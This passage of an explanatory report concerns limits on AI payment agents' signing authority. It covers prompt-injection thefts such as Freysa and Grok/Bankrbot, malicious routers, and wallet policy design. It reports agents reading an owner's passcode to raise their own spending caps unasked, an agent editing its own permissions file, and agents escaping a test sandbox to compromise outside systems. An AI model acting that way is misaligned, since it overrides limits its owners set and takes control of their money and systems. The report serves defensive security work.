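The $6,000 figure is correct only if the agent can't change the $2,000 cap. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026), the Yale and Cornell Tech researchers whose agents paid an impostor while summarizing email, also tested whether agents could change their own caps in *I-HITL*. They gave each agent a Circle wallet holding 10 USDC, with a spending cap of one cent a day. Raising the cap requires a passcode that Circle emails to the wallet's owner. The agent had access to the owner's inbox, as many personal agents do.

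In one experiment, the agent had to pay three invoices of one cent each, without being attacked. Its instructions didn't mention the wallet's daily cap or the passcode for raising it. In results published in October 2026, nine of the ten models read the passcode and raised the cap in at least one of 20 runs. In one run, after the wallet refused the first payment, Claude Sonnet 5 raised the cap from one cent to five dollars, paid all three invoices and told the user what it had done. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model that never tried to raise the cap. It paid up to the limit and reported the unpaid invoices.

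Agents weren't clearly more likely to raise the cap when an attacker's email encouraged them to. With the email, the number of models that raised it at least once fell from nine to seven, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash raised it less often because they sometimes recognized the email as an attack. But the five models that paid the impostor in the summarizing task had to raise the cap first, because the impostor asked for two cents, which was above the cap.

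For an agent that can read the passcode, S includes raising the cap and then sending the money. The worst-case loss was therefore always closer to the wallet's whole balance than to one cent a day, and an operator who looked only at the cap would have underestimated it.

After Breckenridge and colleagues reported the problem in September 2026, Circle added a warning against giving an agent unrestricted access to the inbox that receives the passcodes. The researchers consider the warning sensible but incomplete, because an agent might reach the inbox another way, such as through a browser where the owner is still logged in.

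They also prove, more generally, that no approval procedure can guarantee that a person approved a payment if every message between the person and the payment service passes through a computer that the agent controls. The agent sees everything the person sees, so it can work out what the person would send to approve a payment and send that itself.

A separate device can solve this problem if the service can verify that an approval came from the device, and if the person can approve a specific payment in a way the agent can't fake. A security key with a button but no screen isn't enough, because the person has to rely on the agent's computer to describe the payment. Breckenridge and colleagues built a prototype that shows the request on a phone.

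Agents can also enlarge their authority by editing a file. Researchers found that an injected instruction could make Amp, a coding agent, edit its own settings file to add to the list of commands it could run without asking. A payment agent whose $2,000 cap is stored in a file on its own computer may have the same weakness.

### Eleven attacks and three mechanisms

The Amp attack is one of 11 case studies in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which uses them to argue for enforcing security outside the model. Security researchers demonstrated each attack on a real product, and the paper identifies the established security principles each one violated. In all 11, information flowed where it should not have. In six, the agent had more permissions than its task required, and in three, nothing checked requests properly.

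The paper proposes three mechanisms:

- Provable separation of instructions and data, so that the agent doesn't treat a stranger's text as a command.
- Least-privilege sandboxing, which confines the agent to the permissions its task needs, with a way to verify that the rules match what the user asked for.
- Information-flow control, in which software labels data by source and blocks it from reaching places where it shouldn't go.

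In one case study, an agent called Devin had a tool that could expose programs on its computer to the internet. An attacker's web page got Devin to start a server containing all its files and then use the tool to open it to the attacker. Separation is meant to keep Devin from obeying the page. A sandbox could restrict which programs the tool can expose, and information-flow control could keep private files from reaching an outsider.

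The paper concludes that the three mechanisms would eliminate a large fraction of attacks. The researchers "postulate" this from an analysis of past attacks. They didn't rebuild the 11 products with the mechanisms and attack them again, and they chose cases that illustrate their principles. They also acknowledge that several of the defenses depend on unsolved problems. For example, nobody has a reliable way to translate a request in ordinary English into exact permissions.

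None of the 11 attacks involved a payment, so they only indirectly support limits on signing. But some of the unsolved problems are easier to solve for payments. A rule against sharing "sensitive" data requires someone to decide what is sensitive, while a signer can check an amount, a recipient and a date exactly. A blockchain also accepts no new transfer from an account without valid authorization, so an operator knows where to put the check. For a coding agent, the equivalent check has to cover every command, file and network connection.

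The paper points out another advantage of explicit rules. If the operator removes some permitted actions and changes nothing else, everything the old rules blocked stays blocked. Removing transactions from S therefore can never increase the worst-case loss. Training doesn't guarantee this, because a model that learns to resist one attack may become more vulnerable to another.

A stronger objection is that capable agents will break out of whatever confines them. The paper discusses an incident during internal tests at OpenAI, where some safeguards were disabled and the agents had no direct access to the internet. The agents reached it through a shared service for downloading software packages, then compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outside attacker was directing them. The paper attributes the escape to incomplete enforcement, because the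 package service could send requests that the agents could not.

That explanation is fair, but it also shows how easily an operator can overlook a route around a spending limit. A wallet's cap doesn't limit charges to a credit card saved in the agent's browser. A small signing service on a separate machine should be easier to defend than a package service with many users and functions, but an agent that can find flaws in software may also find one in the signing service, and the cap limits the loss only if that service enforces it.

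### Losses that the signer can't limit

An attacker can profit from an agent without obtaining a signature. In one of the 11 attacks, a hidden instruction in a code file made Claude Code read secrets, such as passwords for online services, and put them in the address it gave to ping, a network command. Looking up the address sent the secrets to the attacker's server. Claude Code asked the user before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running ping.

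If one of the secrets is the wallet's private key or a bank password, the attacker can take money without involving the signer. An operator can prevent this by keeping such credentials off any computer the agent can read. But other information is valuable too. OpenAI's *Prompt injections* gives the example of an email that tricks an agent into finding the user's bank statements and sharing them with the attacker. The agent needs no signature to send an email, so even a spending limit of zero would not prevent this leak.

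An agent that can't sign anything (its S is empty) can still cause a theft by giving bad advice. If it believes the stranger's email and tells the bookkeeper that the timber supplier has a new account, she may pay $4,200 from the wallet she controls, and the firm loses the money. Requiring a person's approval replaces the agent's authority with the person's. If the bookkeeper can send $100,000 with one click, the firm can still lose $100,000, although now a person has to make the mistake as well.

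How much protection this adds depends on whether the person checks anything the agent didn't. The guarantee given by Breckenridge and colleagues explicitly doesn't cover whether people read requests or approve them automatically. Even careful people can approve the wrong thing. In the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, cited by You and colleagues, the signing screen displayed one transaction while the signers signed another.

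Some harms involve no theft. An attacker could make the agent delete the firm's records, publish its customers' addresses, or ignore a real invoice until the supplier stops delivering timber. A strict spending limit can make it easier to block payments to suppliers. If the cap is $2,000 a day, an attacker could get the agent to prepay $2,000 to the firm's own electricity company. The firm then can't pay anyone else until the next day.

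## What happened when attackers targeted agents with real money?

Only one of the cases below is known to be a theft by prompt injection. In May 2026, an attacker took tokens worth at least $150,000 through the chatbot Grok and a trading bot called Bankrbot. The other cases include a game that invited its players to attack, a break-in whose cause is unclear, and a bug report that used worthless test currency. Zscaler found websites aimed at real agents, but nobody has shown that any agent paid.

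### Freysa, a game with a $47,000 prize

On 22 November 2024 the developers of an agent named Freysa opened it to the public as a game. Anyone could pay to send it a message, and the first player to persuade it to release its prize money would keep all of it. Freysa had instructions never to send the money, and the messages were direct prompt injections meant to override them.

According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), 195 players made 482 attempts to get the AI agent Freysa to send them its prize pool. One posed as a security auditor, and others made philosophical or emotional appeals. Freysa had one tool for approving a transfer and another for rejecting it. Its prompt still contained the rule against sending money, but the winner convinced it that the approval tool was for accepting incoming money, then offered a $100 donation.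 Freysa called the tool, which sent the whole pool to the winner. Willison (2024), in *0xfreysa/agent*, published what he thinks was the winning message, which also imitated the start of a new session with an administrator.

Freysa could make only one kind of payment, a transfer of its entire balance of about 13 ether, or $47,316. No limit outside the model protected the money. The developers chose this deliberately because a signer that blocked the transfer would have made the game impossible to win.

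Unlike most attackers, players had to pay for each message. The first cost $10, the price rose by 0.78 percent with each message, and 70 percent of the fees went into the prize. By the end, a message cost about $449, so sending one was worthwhile only if the player thought it had at least a 1 percent chance of winning. The stranger who emails the furniture maker pays nothing and can profit even with a much lower chance of success.

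The developers ran a second, similar game, and a player won $12,920 in much the same way, as The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* reports. In a third, the winner received $20,843 for getting Freysa to say "I love you". The three prizes totaled more than $80,000.

### The theft through Grok and Bankr

Bankr lets people trade cryptocurrency by writing to Bankrbot on the social network X. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. Grok, xAI's chatbot, has an X account and had acquired a wallet this way. Bankr's founder, who goes by 0xDeployer, said nobody at xAI administered the wallet.

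On 4 May 2026 an attacker posted a message in Morse code and got Grok to translate it. Grok's public reply was a plain English request, addressed to Bankrbot, to send three billion DRB tokens to the attacker. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and made the transfer. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the attack largely from other people's posts, because the attacker deleted the original before CryptoSlate could see it.

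Grok translated a puzzle and posted the answer, which is ordinary work for a chatbot and requires no payment tool. The danger came from another program that treated Grok's posts as instructions, so a test that looked only for unauthorized payment calls by Grok would have found nothing wrong.

Bankr said it held no keys to the wallet, but according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr signed and broadcast the transfer. Wherever the key was, a public post from Grok's account was enough to get a six-figure token transfer signed.

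A Bankr membership NFT had given the wallet wider permission to make transfers. BeInCrypto and *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) both report that the attacker sent the NFT to the wallet, while CryptoSlate reports that the attacker found it already there. An outsider expanded the agent's signing authority only if the attacker sent the NFT.

The accounts report the same number of tokens but different values. BeInCrypto gives a value of roughly $150,000 in one place and about $174,000 at the time of the transfer in another. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* gives about $200,000, and Crowdfund Insider's *DeFi and Crypto Ecosystem Faces Considerable Threats from Supply Chain Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives $204,000. The attacker quickly moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them.

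0xDeployer said about 80 percent of the money was returned. If so, and if the attacker kept the rest, the final loss was between $30,000 and $41,000. The remaining 20 percent was still in dispute when BeInCrypto and CryptoSlate reported on it. CryptoSlate describes part of the money as an informal bug bounty, a reward for finding the flaw. The DRB Task Force, which speaks for the token's community, called the incident theft and said the attacker offered to return 80 percent only after the community had obtained his personal details. The payment was not reversed on the blockchain, and an attacker who had hidden his identity better might have kept all of the money.

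An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored replies from Grok, to stop one model from passing an injection to another. The developers lost this block when they rewrote the software. It would have stopped this attack, but it covered only one channel. A limit on the agent's signing authority would have worked whichever channel the attacker used. CryptoSlate lists three such limits that could have changed the outcome: a list of permitted recipients, a spending limit, and confirmation by a person.

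Bankr's documentation describes several access controls, including recipient allowlists and a read-only mode. These controls are optional, so an owner has to turn them on, and nobody was managing Grok's wallet. A wallet that software creates automatically may keep its default settings indefinitely.

Bankr has since put a stricter block on Grok's replies. It also pointed owners to a setting that stops Bankrbot from acting on replies on X, and to restrictions on the keys and internet addresses that programs use to reach Bankr. That setting would have prevented the theft if it had been on. Restricting internet addresses would probably not have helped, because the order arrived as a post.

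### A larger loss without an attack

A spending limit also protects against mistakes. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* describes a case in which a stranger asked an agent named Lobstar Wilde for 4 SOL (the Solana blockchain's currency), then worth about $320. The agent sent all of its roughly 52 million tokens, which its operator valued at about $450,000. According to the report that the paper cites, this was the agent's error and not an attack.

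This was more than twice the value of the tokens taken through Grok. A cap of $3,200, ten times what the stranger asked for, would have saved more than 99 percent of the money. The paper proposes checking an agent's payments against limits its operator registered in advance. This check needs only the amount and the recipient, so it gives the same result whether the agent was attacked or confused.

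### Fourteen more Bankr wallets

On 20 May 2026, a little over two weeks after the Grok theft, Bankr halted transactions because users reported compromised wallets. It later found that someone had gained access to 14 wallets, according to BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached*. Bankr's agent told one user that their balances of two tokens were already zero. The company promised to reimburse the victims.

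The evidence doesn't establish that someone had found a new way to inject instructions into Bankrbot, although the timing might suggest it. Bankr was still investigating, and it was unclear whether the intruder used the agent, a stolen key or an old approval, or what part, if any, a model played. Until the route is known, it isn't possible to say which limit was missing.

Bankr told the victims to stop sending money to the affected addresses, create new seed phrases (the lists of words from which a wallet derives its keys) on clean devices, and check their computers for malware. Those steps make most sense if someone had copied the keys. But they are weak evidence of that, because a careful company would also recommend them before it knew the cause, and Bankr also told users to cancel spending permissions, which addresses a different problem.

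### The AgentKit report

The bug report about Coinbase's AgentKit involved no theft. x402warden filed it on 24 February 2026, 13 days after Coinbase launched its wallets for agents, and published it on 11 April.

The attack was a chat message ordering an immediate transfer. The agent, running on GPT-4o mini, called its transfer tool and sent 0.00005 ether, half the balance it had just reported. This happened on a test network, where ether has no value. The setup lacked a confirmation step between the model's call and the transfer. It also let the agent run commands on other computers.

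The test is weak evidence about prompt injection because x402warden typed the order into the agent's chat as its user, rather than hiding it in an email or web page. A wallet agent is supposed to make the payments its user orders. But an operator who let the public write to such an agent, or had it read outsiders' mail, would be relying entirely on the model to tell good orders from bad ones.

According to x402warden, Coinbase confirmed the finding, rated it medium severity and paid a $2,000 reward. x402warden thought the rating was too low because the agent could do more than move money. The developers had apparently considered the problem, since one part of AgentKit contained a warning about skipping confirmation, but the part that handled ordinary transfers had none. x402warden recommends confirmation for payments, fixed lists of permitted actions and safer example code, but doesn't report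 whether Coinbase changed the software.

### Stolen keys

Many thefts from people who use agents need no prompt injection. *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a campaign in which victims installed a fake AI trading agent. Its malware replaced their browser wallets with copies that sent their passwords to the attackers.

A skill is an add-on for an agent, a folder of instructions and files that a user copies to the agent's computer to teach it a task. During July 2026 one malicious skill reached more than 1.7 million installations, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). It collected login keys, cloud passwords and the settings files of software projects, where developers sometimes also keep wallet keys. The sites hosting the skill removed it within 12 hours of being told, but users still had their copies because no mechanism exists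 for recalling a skill. The number of installations doesn't measure how many people lost anything.

These thefts sometimes overlap with prompt injection. Crowdfund Insider describes a campaign named TrapDoor that aimed dozens of malicious software packages at cryptocurrency and AI developers and also used prompt injection. Whichever method the thief uses, a signing service's rules no longer apply once the thief has copied the key.

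### Routers that change the model's answer

An attacker can also alter a model's output after the model has done its job correctly. Many developers connect their agents to models through a router, a service that forwards requests to a provider and returns the answers. Routers can be cheaper, offer many models under one account, and provide access to models that are hard to buy in some regions. All requests and answers pass through the router in plain text.

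Suppose the furniture maker's agent uses a dishonest router. The model reads the real invoice, ignores the stranger's email and produces a call to pay the timber supplier $4,200. The router replaces the account number and passes the call on. This would work even if the model resisted every prompt injection, because the major providers don't sign the calls their models produce, so the firm's software can't detect the change.

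Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones by sending a coding agent's traffic through each and running every returned tool call in a sandbox. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code. Seventeen free routers led to someone using cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one led to the theft of ether from a planted private key.

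*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) reports that the stolen ether was worth less than $50. Frances, writing for Coinspeaker, quotes a post on X in which Shou said that a router had drained a client's $500,000 wallet. That theft isn't among the study's reported findings, so the claim depends on Shou's post.

The researchers caught nine malicious routers among 428, or 2.1 percent. That rate doesn't describe routers in general, because most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the researchers left out services for large companies. They could also have missed malicious routers in the sample that attack only under certain conditions. One router they caught did nothing malicious for the first 50 requests, and another attacked only agents that ran commands without asking and were working in one of two programming languages. The nine routers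 altered software commands rather than payments, but a router that can alter commands can also alter payments.

Asking a person to confirm each command would catch some of this, but many users turn confirmation off. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured relays as decoys, and the relays soon carried other people's traffic. That traffic included 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, 401 of which ran commands without confirmation.

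A trustworthy router can also become dangerous. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that in March 2026 attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used router program, and that the code could read every request and response on the affected systems.

Liu and colleagues tested a filter that blocked downloads from unfamiliar sites and packages missing from an approved list. It stopped every ordinary attack in their synthetic tests and wrongly blocked 1 percent of harmless commands. Attackers who knew about the filter got past it every time. The researchers want providers to sign each tool call so that the agent's software can detect whether the call was changed. Signing would protect the furniture maker's account number, but not a password or private key that the router had already read.

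### Why these cases give no rate

A single case can show that a particular limit would have mattered. If Bankr's signer had refused to send more than $2,000 a day from Grok's wallet, the attacker couldn't have taken three billion tokens in one transfer, because the tokens were worth more than the limit.

It is unclear how often such thefts happen, because nobody has published how many agents control money or how many attacks they have faced. When a signing service refuses a stranger's payment, the only record may be a line in a private log, and the company has little reason to announce it. Successful thefts can also go unnoticed. The Grok theft took place in public posts and on a public ledger, but a furniture maker whose agent paid a false invoice by bank transfer might record it as ordinary invoice fraud.

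Freysa is the exception because its failed attempts were public, but one success in 482 messages isn't a reliable success rate either. The game stopped at the first success, and players could learn from one another's failures. Willison points out that the prompt and source code were public, so players could also have practiced on their own copies, and the count wouldn't include those attempts.

The missing limits in these cases are also weak evidence of how much limits reduce theft overall. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 percent of agents with wallets have no spending cap. Even if caps had no effect on theft, three thefts chosen at random would all involve uncapped agents about 86 percent of the time (0.95^3). Measuring the effect of caps would require counting the agents that had them, including those that lost nothing.

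## How can an agent's signing authority be limited?

The furniture maker wants its agent to pay only known suppliers. It can write this rule in the agent's prompt, in the code of the payment tool, in the signing service, or in a smart contract that holds the money. The rule is much easier to get around in some of these places than in others, even if the wording is the same.

### Four places for the same rule

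An attacker who controls the model's output can ignore a rule in the prompt, because no other software enforces it. The AI agent Freysa sent $47,316 even though its prompt prohibited sending money. The rule is still worth including because it helps the agent avoid mistakes when nobody is attacking it. For protection against attackers, the Frontier Model Forum recommends limits outside the agent's reasoning, which text in the context window cannot override.

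A check in the payment tool's code runs no matter what the model writes, so the tool can reject a recipient chosen by an attacker who controls the tool call. This protection fails if the agent can also edit files or run commands on the same computer, because the attacker can then change the check or contact the signing service without using the tool.

A signing service on a separate computer closes that gap. The attacker can request anything but gets a signature only for what the rules accept. The agent's login must not also let it change the rules. According to Coinbase's developer guide *Policy Engine*, a program can change signing policies only if its API key (the credential it uses to reach the service) includes a specific permission. A developer can give the agent a key without that permission.

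The blockchain's computers run a wallet contract's code, so rules written into that code apply even if an attacker breaks into the signing service or steals the agent's key. But an ordinary account that installs contract code under EIP-7702 keeps its original private key, and Ethereum warns that this key can bypass any signing policy. A firm that upgrades an old wallet this way has to keep the original key out of the agent's reach.

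Neither a signing service nor a wallet contract can stop someone from using a token approval that is already in force.

### From the tool call to the signature

Suppose the stranger's email has worked, and the model produces a call to pay 4,200 USDC to the stranger's address. MetaMask's *Architecture* describes how one wallet maker's service for agents can simulate a request, scan it for threats, check it against policies and wait for a person. With a payment tool in front and a wallet contract behind, the request goes through eight steps, and it can fail at any of them:

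1. The payment tool checks the call. It can reject an incomplete address or an invoice number that isn't in the firm's books.
2. The signing service checks the agent's login. If the bookkeeper has revoked it, the request goes no further.
3. The service simulates the transaction, running it on a copy of the ledger to see which balances would change.
4. A scanner looks for signs of known scams.
5. The policy engine, software that accepts or refuses each request according to fixed rules, checks the amount, the recipient and anything else the operator has specified.
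6. If the policy requires approval or the scanner has raised a warning, the service waits for a person.
7. The service signs, and the wallet contract checks the signature and applies its own rules.
8. The token contract checks the balance and moves the money.

The stranger's payment is an ordinary transfer to an ordinary address. A simulation would show what the call describes, and a scanner would probably recognize the address only if someone had reported it. A supplier list in either the policy engine or the wallet contract would stop the payment. A bookkeeper might also stop it if she noticed that the address was new.

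### Session keys

A session key is a secondary signing key that is valid only for certain actions and for a limited time. The bookkeeper keeps the owner's key, and the agent uses the session key. Someone who steals a session key can do only what the session permits, and only until it ends.

ERC-4337 provides a way to build this into a smart-contract account:

1. The bookkeeper uses the owner's key to register the session key with the account, along with its limits.
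2. To make a payment, the agent's software prepares a UserOperation, a request that names the account, the action and the most it will pay in fees. The software signs it with the session key.
3. A bundler, a computer that collects these requests from many users, puts the request in an ordinary transaction and sends it to a shared contract called the EntryPoint.
4. The EntryPoint calls a function in the firm's account named validateUserOp. The account's code checks the signature and can check the limits for that key. It also returns the earliest and latest times at which the request is valid.
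5. If the request passes, the EntryPoint tells the account to carry out the action.

Under ERC-4337, each account's code determines what counts as a valid signature. Session keys and spending caps are optional features that a wallet maker adds, so a wallet can comply with the standard without either. The standard was apparently still under review in December 2025, judging by Ethereum's list.

ERC-4337 also numbers requests so that nobody can submit the same one twice. An account can use a separate series of numbers for administrative requests, so a request to remove a session key doesn't have to wait for queued payments.

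Alchemy sells agent wallets, and its guide *Agent wallets* (2026) lists the limits its session keys support. The owner can cap the total transfers and approvals of one token, cap network fees, or restrict the key to one contract or to particular functions. Every permission has an expiry date. A "root" permission removes all limits, and Alchemy warns developers against granting it just to save time.

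Narrow session keys make an agent less flexible. If the timber supplier switches to a different dollar token, the agent can't pay until the bookkeeper signs a new grant.

### Requesting and delegating permission

Wallets need some way to ask an owner for limited permission, and agents need some way to use it. Isailovic, Rein and colleagues (2024), in *ERC-7715*, propose a standard for the request. McPeck, Finlay and colleagues (2024), in *ERC-7710*, propose one for using the permission afterwards. Both were still drafts in April 2026. For the furniture maker, they would work together like this:

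1. The agent's application asks the wallet for permission to spend, say, 5,000 USDC a day until the end of the month. It names the account that will use the permission.
2. The wallet shows the request to the bookkeeper, who accepts or rejects it. If the application allows changes, the wallet can raise or lower the amount.
3. The wallet returns the terms it has granted, a reference to the permission, and the address of a delegation manager, a contract that checks permissions.
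4. To pay an invoice, the agent's account sends the reference and the proposed payment to the delegation manager.
5. The delegation manager checks that the permission is valid and covers the payment, then calls the firm's account, which pays.

The request standard is still a draft, but the MetaMask wallet supports it from version 13.23.0. MetaMask gives the example of an application that may spend 10 USDC a day for a month to buy ether.

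ERC-7715 defines a rule for expiry but leaves most other kinds of permission to later standards. Its example request limits the amount and the time but not the recipient. An attacker who controlled an agent with such a permission could send the whole allowance to their own address. A daily allowance therefore doesn't replace a list of approved suppliers, and a firm has to check whether its wallet supports both.

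An agent can also lose a permission while it is working, either because the owner revokes it or because a change on the blockchain invalidates it after a simulation has succeeded. Ethereum's guidance is that developers should prepare for this, which may mean asking the owner for permission again. An agent that pays bills overnight would then have to wait until the owner responds in the morning.

### Policy engines and protected keys

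A policy engine protects the money only if nobody can get a signature without passing its checks. Alchemy describes two ways to do this. Turnkey, a wallet company, puts the key and the policy engine in the same secure enclave, an area of a computer isolated from the rest of its software. Cobo splits the key among independent parties, who compute a signature together without any of them having the whole key. Its server checks whether a request is of a permitted type and satisfies the rules, and whether the running totals are within their limits.

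The enclave protects against an intruder on the same machine who tries to read the key or bypass the rules. Splitting the key protects it against a break-in at one of the parties, but this protects the rules only if the other parties refuse to sign anything that hasn't passed the check. With either method, the agent can't pay anyone while the provider's signing service is down.

The order of the rules can change the outcome. Coinbase's engine reads them from the top and applies the first one that matches. Suppose the furniture maker's first rule accepts all payments under $5,000 and the second rejects all unfamiliar recipients. The engine would accept the $4,200 payment to the stranger under the first rule and never reach the second. It rejects any request that matches no rule.

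### Caps

A spending cap can apply to each transaction, to a period, or to both. Circle requires a custom limit to include four caps (per transaction, day, week and month), each at least as large as the one before it. A small monthly cap limits the losses from a slow theft that stays under the daily cap.

A daily cap that resets at midnight can give an attacker an extra day's allowance. MetaMask's *Outflow policy* describes a cap that avoids this by applying to any 24-hour period.

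Caps can also unexpectedly block legitimate work. If an agent swaps $10 of USDC for ether and then swaps the ether for DAI, another dollar-pegged token, MetaMask counts $20 toward the cap, even though the owner still has about $10. A trading agent could therefore use up its limit without spending anything. An agent that only pays invoices wouldn't have this problem.

No cap can separate the stranger's invoice from the real one, because both are for the same amount.

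### Allowlists

An allowlist can name recipients, contracts or functions. When the agent pays a supplier in USDC, it sends the transaction to the USDC contract, with the supplier's address inside the call. If a rule checks only where the transaction goes, allowing USDC payments to the supplier also allows them to anyone else, including the stranger. The firm needs a rule that checks the recipient inside the call, and another that permits the "transfer" function but not "approve".

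A limit on ether has a similar gap. Coinbase's *EVM Policies*, a set of sample rules, includes one that caps the ether in each transaction. A USDC transfer contains no ether, so this rule alone would let an agent send any amount of USDC.

Blocklists are much weaker, because an attacker can create a new address in seconds at no cost. They may catch a known thief who has been careless.

An allowlist delays payments to new suppliers and to those that change their accounts, because someone has to add each address before the agent can pay it. This may take a few minutes a month for a firm with 20 regular suppliers, but an agent that buys from a different website every hour could hardly work.

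### Expiry, delays and revocation

An expiry date ends authority that everyone has forgotten about. Agents on Amazon Web Services can use Coinbase wallets with permissions that last 7, 30, 60 or 90 days, and the default is 30. Expiry does little against an attack on the first day, and an attack may be over within minutes. The agent also stops paying bills if nobody renews the permission. The Frontier Model Forum discusses granting permission for one task and removing it straight afterwards, but notes that this is awkward for recurring work, which is one of the main reasons to have an agent.

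A delay holds a payment for a fixed time, during which the owner can cancel it. If the wait is 48 hours and the bookkeeper checks the queue every day, she has at least one chance to notice a false payment. If nobody checks, the theft still happens two days later. Delaying every payment would make trading impossible and could make some bills late. Delaying only the first payment to a new address disrupts much less and still covers the payment that the stranger needs.

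Revocation is fastest when a server enforces the permission. Alchemy says its command-line sessions, Turnkey and Cobo can all refuse an agent's next request as soon as the owner revokes access. When the permission is in a wallet contract, the owner has to send a transaction, and the agent can keep spending until the network processes it. But an intruder on the server can't switch off a rule in a contract. Alchemy recommends a server check for speed, with the contract's rules as a backup. It sells both kinds, so it benefits from this advice, but the reasoning is sound.

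Neither expiry nor revocation cancels the token approvals an agent has already granted. After a suspected attack, the bookkeeper should cut off the agent first and then cancel those approvals. In an ordinary wallet, each cancellation takes a separate transaction.

### A policy for the invoice agent

The following policy uses plain English rather than any product's format. The amounts assume that the furniture maker's largest regular invoice is just under $5,000.

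| | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuse all token approvals, on every contract. | An approval lets someone else withdraw money later, without another request to the signer. |
| 2 | Refuse all signed messages, including permits and ERC-3009 payment orders, and all raw hashes. | A message can authorize a withdrawal without the agent ever sending a transaction. |
| 3 | Refuse new keys, changes of owner and code installations. | Any of these could give an attacker authority that the other rules don't cover. |
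| 4 | Accept calls to the "transfer" function of the USDC contract on Ethereum, if they also satisfy rules 5 to 8. | Paying invoices requires nothing else. |
| 5 | The recipient's address must be on the supplier list. | This stops the stranger's payment. |
| 6 | Each payment must be 5,000 USDC or less. | One mistake can't cost more than a large invoice. |
| 7 | Payments must total no more than 10,000 USDC in any 24 hours and 25,000 in any 30 days. | An attacker can't get around rule 6 by making many payments. |
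| 8 | Network fees must total no more than $20 a day. | An attacker could otherwise waste the firm's ether on needlessly high fees. |
| 9 | Hold a payment to a listed supplier for the bookkeeper's approval if it exceeds a limit in rule 6 or 7. | An unusually large order shouldn't require a new policy. |
| 10 | Add an address to the supplier list only after a call to a phone number already on file, and wait 48 hours before the first payment. | The missing information has to come from somewhere other than the email. |
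| 11 | Refuse everything else. | The policy's author will have forgotten something. |
| 12 | End the agent's authority after 30 days unless the owner renews it. | A forgotten agent can't keep spending. |
| 13 | Let only the owner change the policy or the supplier list, from a device the agent can't use. | An agent that can edit the list can pay anyone. |

Rules 1 to 3 protect the firm from its own later changes to the policy, even though rule 11 already refuses whatever the policy doesn't mention. Suppose an employee adds a rule that accepts all calls to the USDC contract after a payment fails. In an engine that applies the first matching rule, USDC approvals remain blocked as long as the refusals come before the new rule.

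Permits need their own rule because many wallets treat signing a message as a different operation from signing a transaction. Coinbase has separate rules for transactions, plain messages, typed data and raw hashes. Permits use typed data, a structured format. One of Coinbase's sample rules accepts typed data meant for an approved contract. If that contract is USDC's, the rule accepts a permit for any spender, because it doesn't check the spender field.

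A raw hash is a short fingerprint of a message or transaction. The fingerprint doesn't show what a signature would authorize, so Coinbase's policy engine can only accept all requests to sign raw hashes or reject them all. An agent that pays invoices doesn't need to make these requests.

Under this policy, an outsider who takes over the agent can't get any money from the signer unless the bookkeeper adds the outsider's address to the list. The outsider could still make the agent pay real suppliers too early or twice, up to 25,000 USDC in 30 days, and waste up to $600 on fees. Suppliers would probably return the extra payments, but the firm might be short of cash until they did.

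The policy also rules out some useful work. The agent can't trade on a decentralized exchange, because that usually requires an approval, and it can't use online services that collect money through signed payment orders. A firm that needed the agent to trade could permit approvals only for one named contract and the exact amount of each trade. On some networks, MetaMask combines the approval and the trade in a single transaction. If the trade uses the full approved amount, no approval is left for anyone to exploit.

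### MetaMask, Coinbase and Circle

All three companies offer wallets designed for agents, but no two wallets have the same default limits. In the table, x402 is a protocol that online services use to charge USDC for each request, and Permit2 is a shared contract that lets people grant token approvals by signing messages.

| | MetaMask, Guard Mode | Coinbase, Agentic Wallet MCP | Circle, agent wallet |
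|---|---|---|---|
| Starting limit | The user chooses one at the first transaction | The user sets caps by hand | 100 USDC a month |
| What the caps cover | Total value leaving the wallet in any 24 hours | Each payment and each session | USDC and EURC per transaction, day, week and month |
| Who can receive money | Addresses on the user's lists, or others with approval | Services that charge through x402 | Anyone, unless the owner sets address rules |
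| How to loosen a limit | Approve the change with a second factor | Change it in the wallet's own interface | Confirm the change with a one-time passcode |
| Main gap for the furniture maker | The cap doesn't count signed messages such as Permit2 | The agent can't pay a supplier that doesn't use x402 | The caps don't cover other tokens |

MetaMask's *Trading modes* also describes Beast Mode, for users who want fewer interruptions. It has no allowlists and no cap, and requires approval only when a scanner flags a transaction as malicious or risky. If the scanner misses an attack, the user could lose the whole wallet. MetaMask recommends Guard Mode for most users and selects it when an automated setup doesn't specify a mode. Switching to Guard Mode takes effect at once, while switching to Beast Mode needs the user's approval. This asymmetry is sensible because an attacker who makes the rules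 stricter can only inconvenience the user.

MetaMask's modes don't limit users who supply their own key, because they apply only when MetaMask keeps the key on its servers. The allowlists are more important than the cap, because MetaMask warns that it can't always track money leaving the wallet, for example when it can't simulate a transaction. It tells users to rely on their allowlists in those cases.

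The simplest approach is to leave out the dangerous tool, as Coinbase's wallet does. The agent can pay for x402 services but can't send money to an address of its choice. Coinbase's example limits are $0.05 per payment and $5 per session, and Coinbase says only the user can change them. This suits an agent that buys data a few cents at a time. For other work, Coinbase offers a command-line version that can also send and trade. It has spending limits and automatically screens for sanctioned or high-risk addresses, but the stranger's new address would probably pass.

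Developers who write their own rules with Coinbase's policy engine get more control but can also make more mistakes. The sample dollar limits in Coinbase's guide apply to each transaction, not to the daily total. The engine evaluates dollar limits only on main networks, so developers can't test them with worthless test currency.

Circle is the only one of the three that sets a low cap by default. That could have helped protect a wallet like Grok's, which nobody was managing. But the cap is too low for a single timber invoice, so the furniture maker would have to raise it, and the protection would then depend on the limits the firm chose.

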